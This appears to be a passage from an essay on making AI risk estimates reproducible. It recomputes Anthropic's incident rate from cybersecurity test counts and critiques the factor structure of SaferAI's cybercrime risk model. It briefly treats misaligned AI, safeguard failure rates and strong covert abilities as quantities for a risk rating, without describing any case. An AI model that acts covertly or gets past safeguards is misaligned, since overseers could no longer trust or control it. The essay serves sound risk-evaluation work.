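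Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are easier to work with because the company gave counts. Its first review covered about 141,000 runs and found three incidents, according to thezvi. A uniform prior gives a rate of about 2.8 per 100,000 and the Jeffreys prior about 2.5, so the choice between them makes little difference. Readers can learn little about catastrophic misalignment from this calculation, but it shows that Anthropic can publish evidence in a form outsiders can use.

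A reader could recompute most of the August rating if Anthropic published about a dozen numbers, even as ranges. It would need to give a probability, an expected harm and a failure rate for safeguards for each of the three types of misalignment. It would also need to give an estimate for each of the two risks that it assesses separately, and the chance of strong covert abilities. These numbers would reveal much less about how to build a model than the evidence behind them would.

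SaferAI's model is easier to recompute with a different prior because its result is calculated from named factors. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, and that each attempt has a 5% chance of success and does $500,000 of damage if it succeeds. The expected damage is $50 million a year. A reader who thinks the chance of success is 10% gets $100 million. Murray and colleagues also asked experts for a most likely value and a range for each factor, so a reader who has those answers can fit a different distribution to them.

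It is harder to change the starting point for attacks that use AI. In SaferAI's pilot, some experts raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% without AI to 60% with it. Three rules fit that answer: AI adds 35 percentage points, multiplies the odds by 4.5, or multiplies the probability by 2.4. A reader who thinks the chance without AI is only 10% would get 45% with AI under the first rule, 33% under the second and 24% under the third. The odds form of Bayes' rule doesn't show which is right, because it describes how evidence changes people's beliefs about an attack, whereas the AI model changes how often attacks succeed. To find out, SaferAI would have to ask the experts for their estimates at several starting points.

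The other weak point is that SaferAI treats its factors as independent, although more criminals may attempt an attack if each success pays better. Suppose the number of attacks and the damage per attack each have the lognormal spread from the earlier example, in which the 95th percentile was ten times the median. A correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms would make the expected damage about 2.7 times as large as under independence. SaferAI acknowledges the problem but has not modelled such links, because experts would then have to estimate their strength too. It has published the code for its simulated experts and promised to release all nine completed models. With a complete model, readers could add the links themselves and see how much the result changes.
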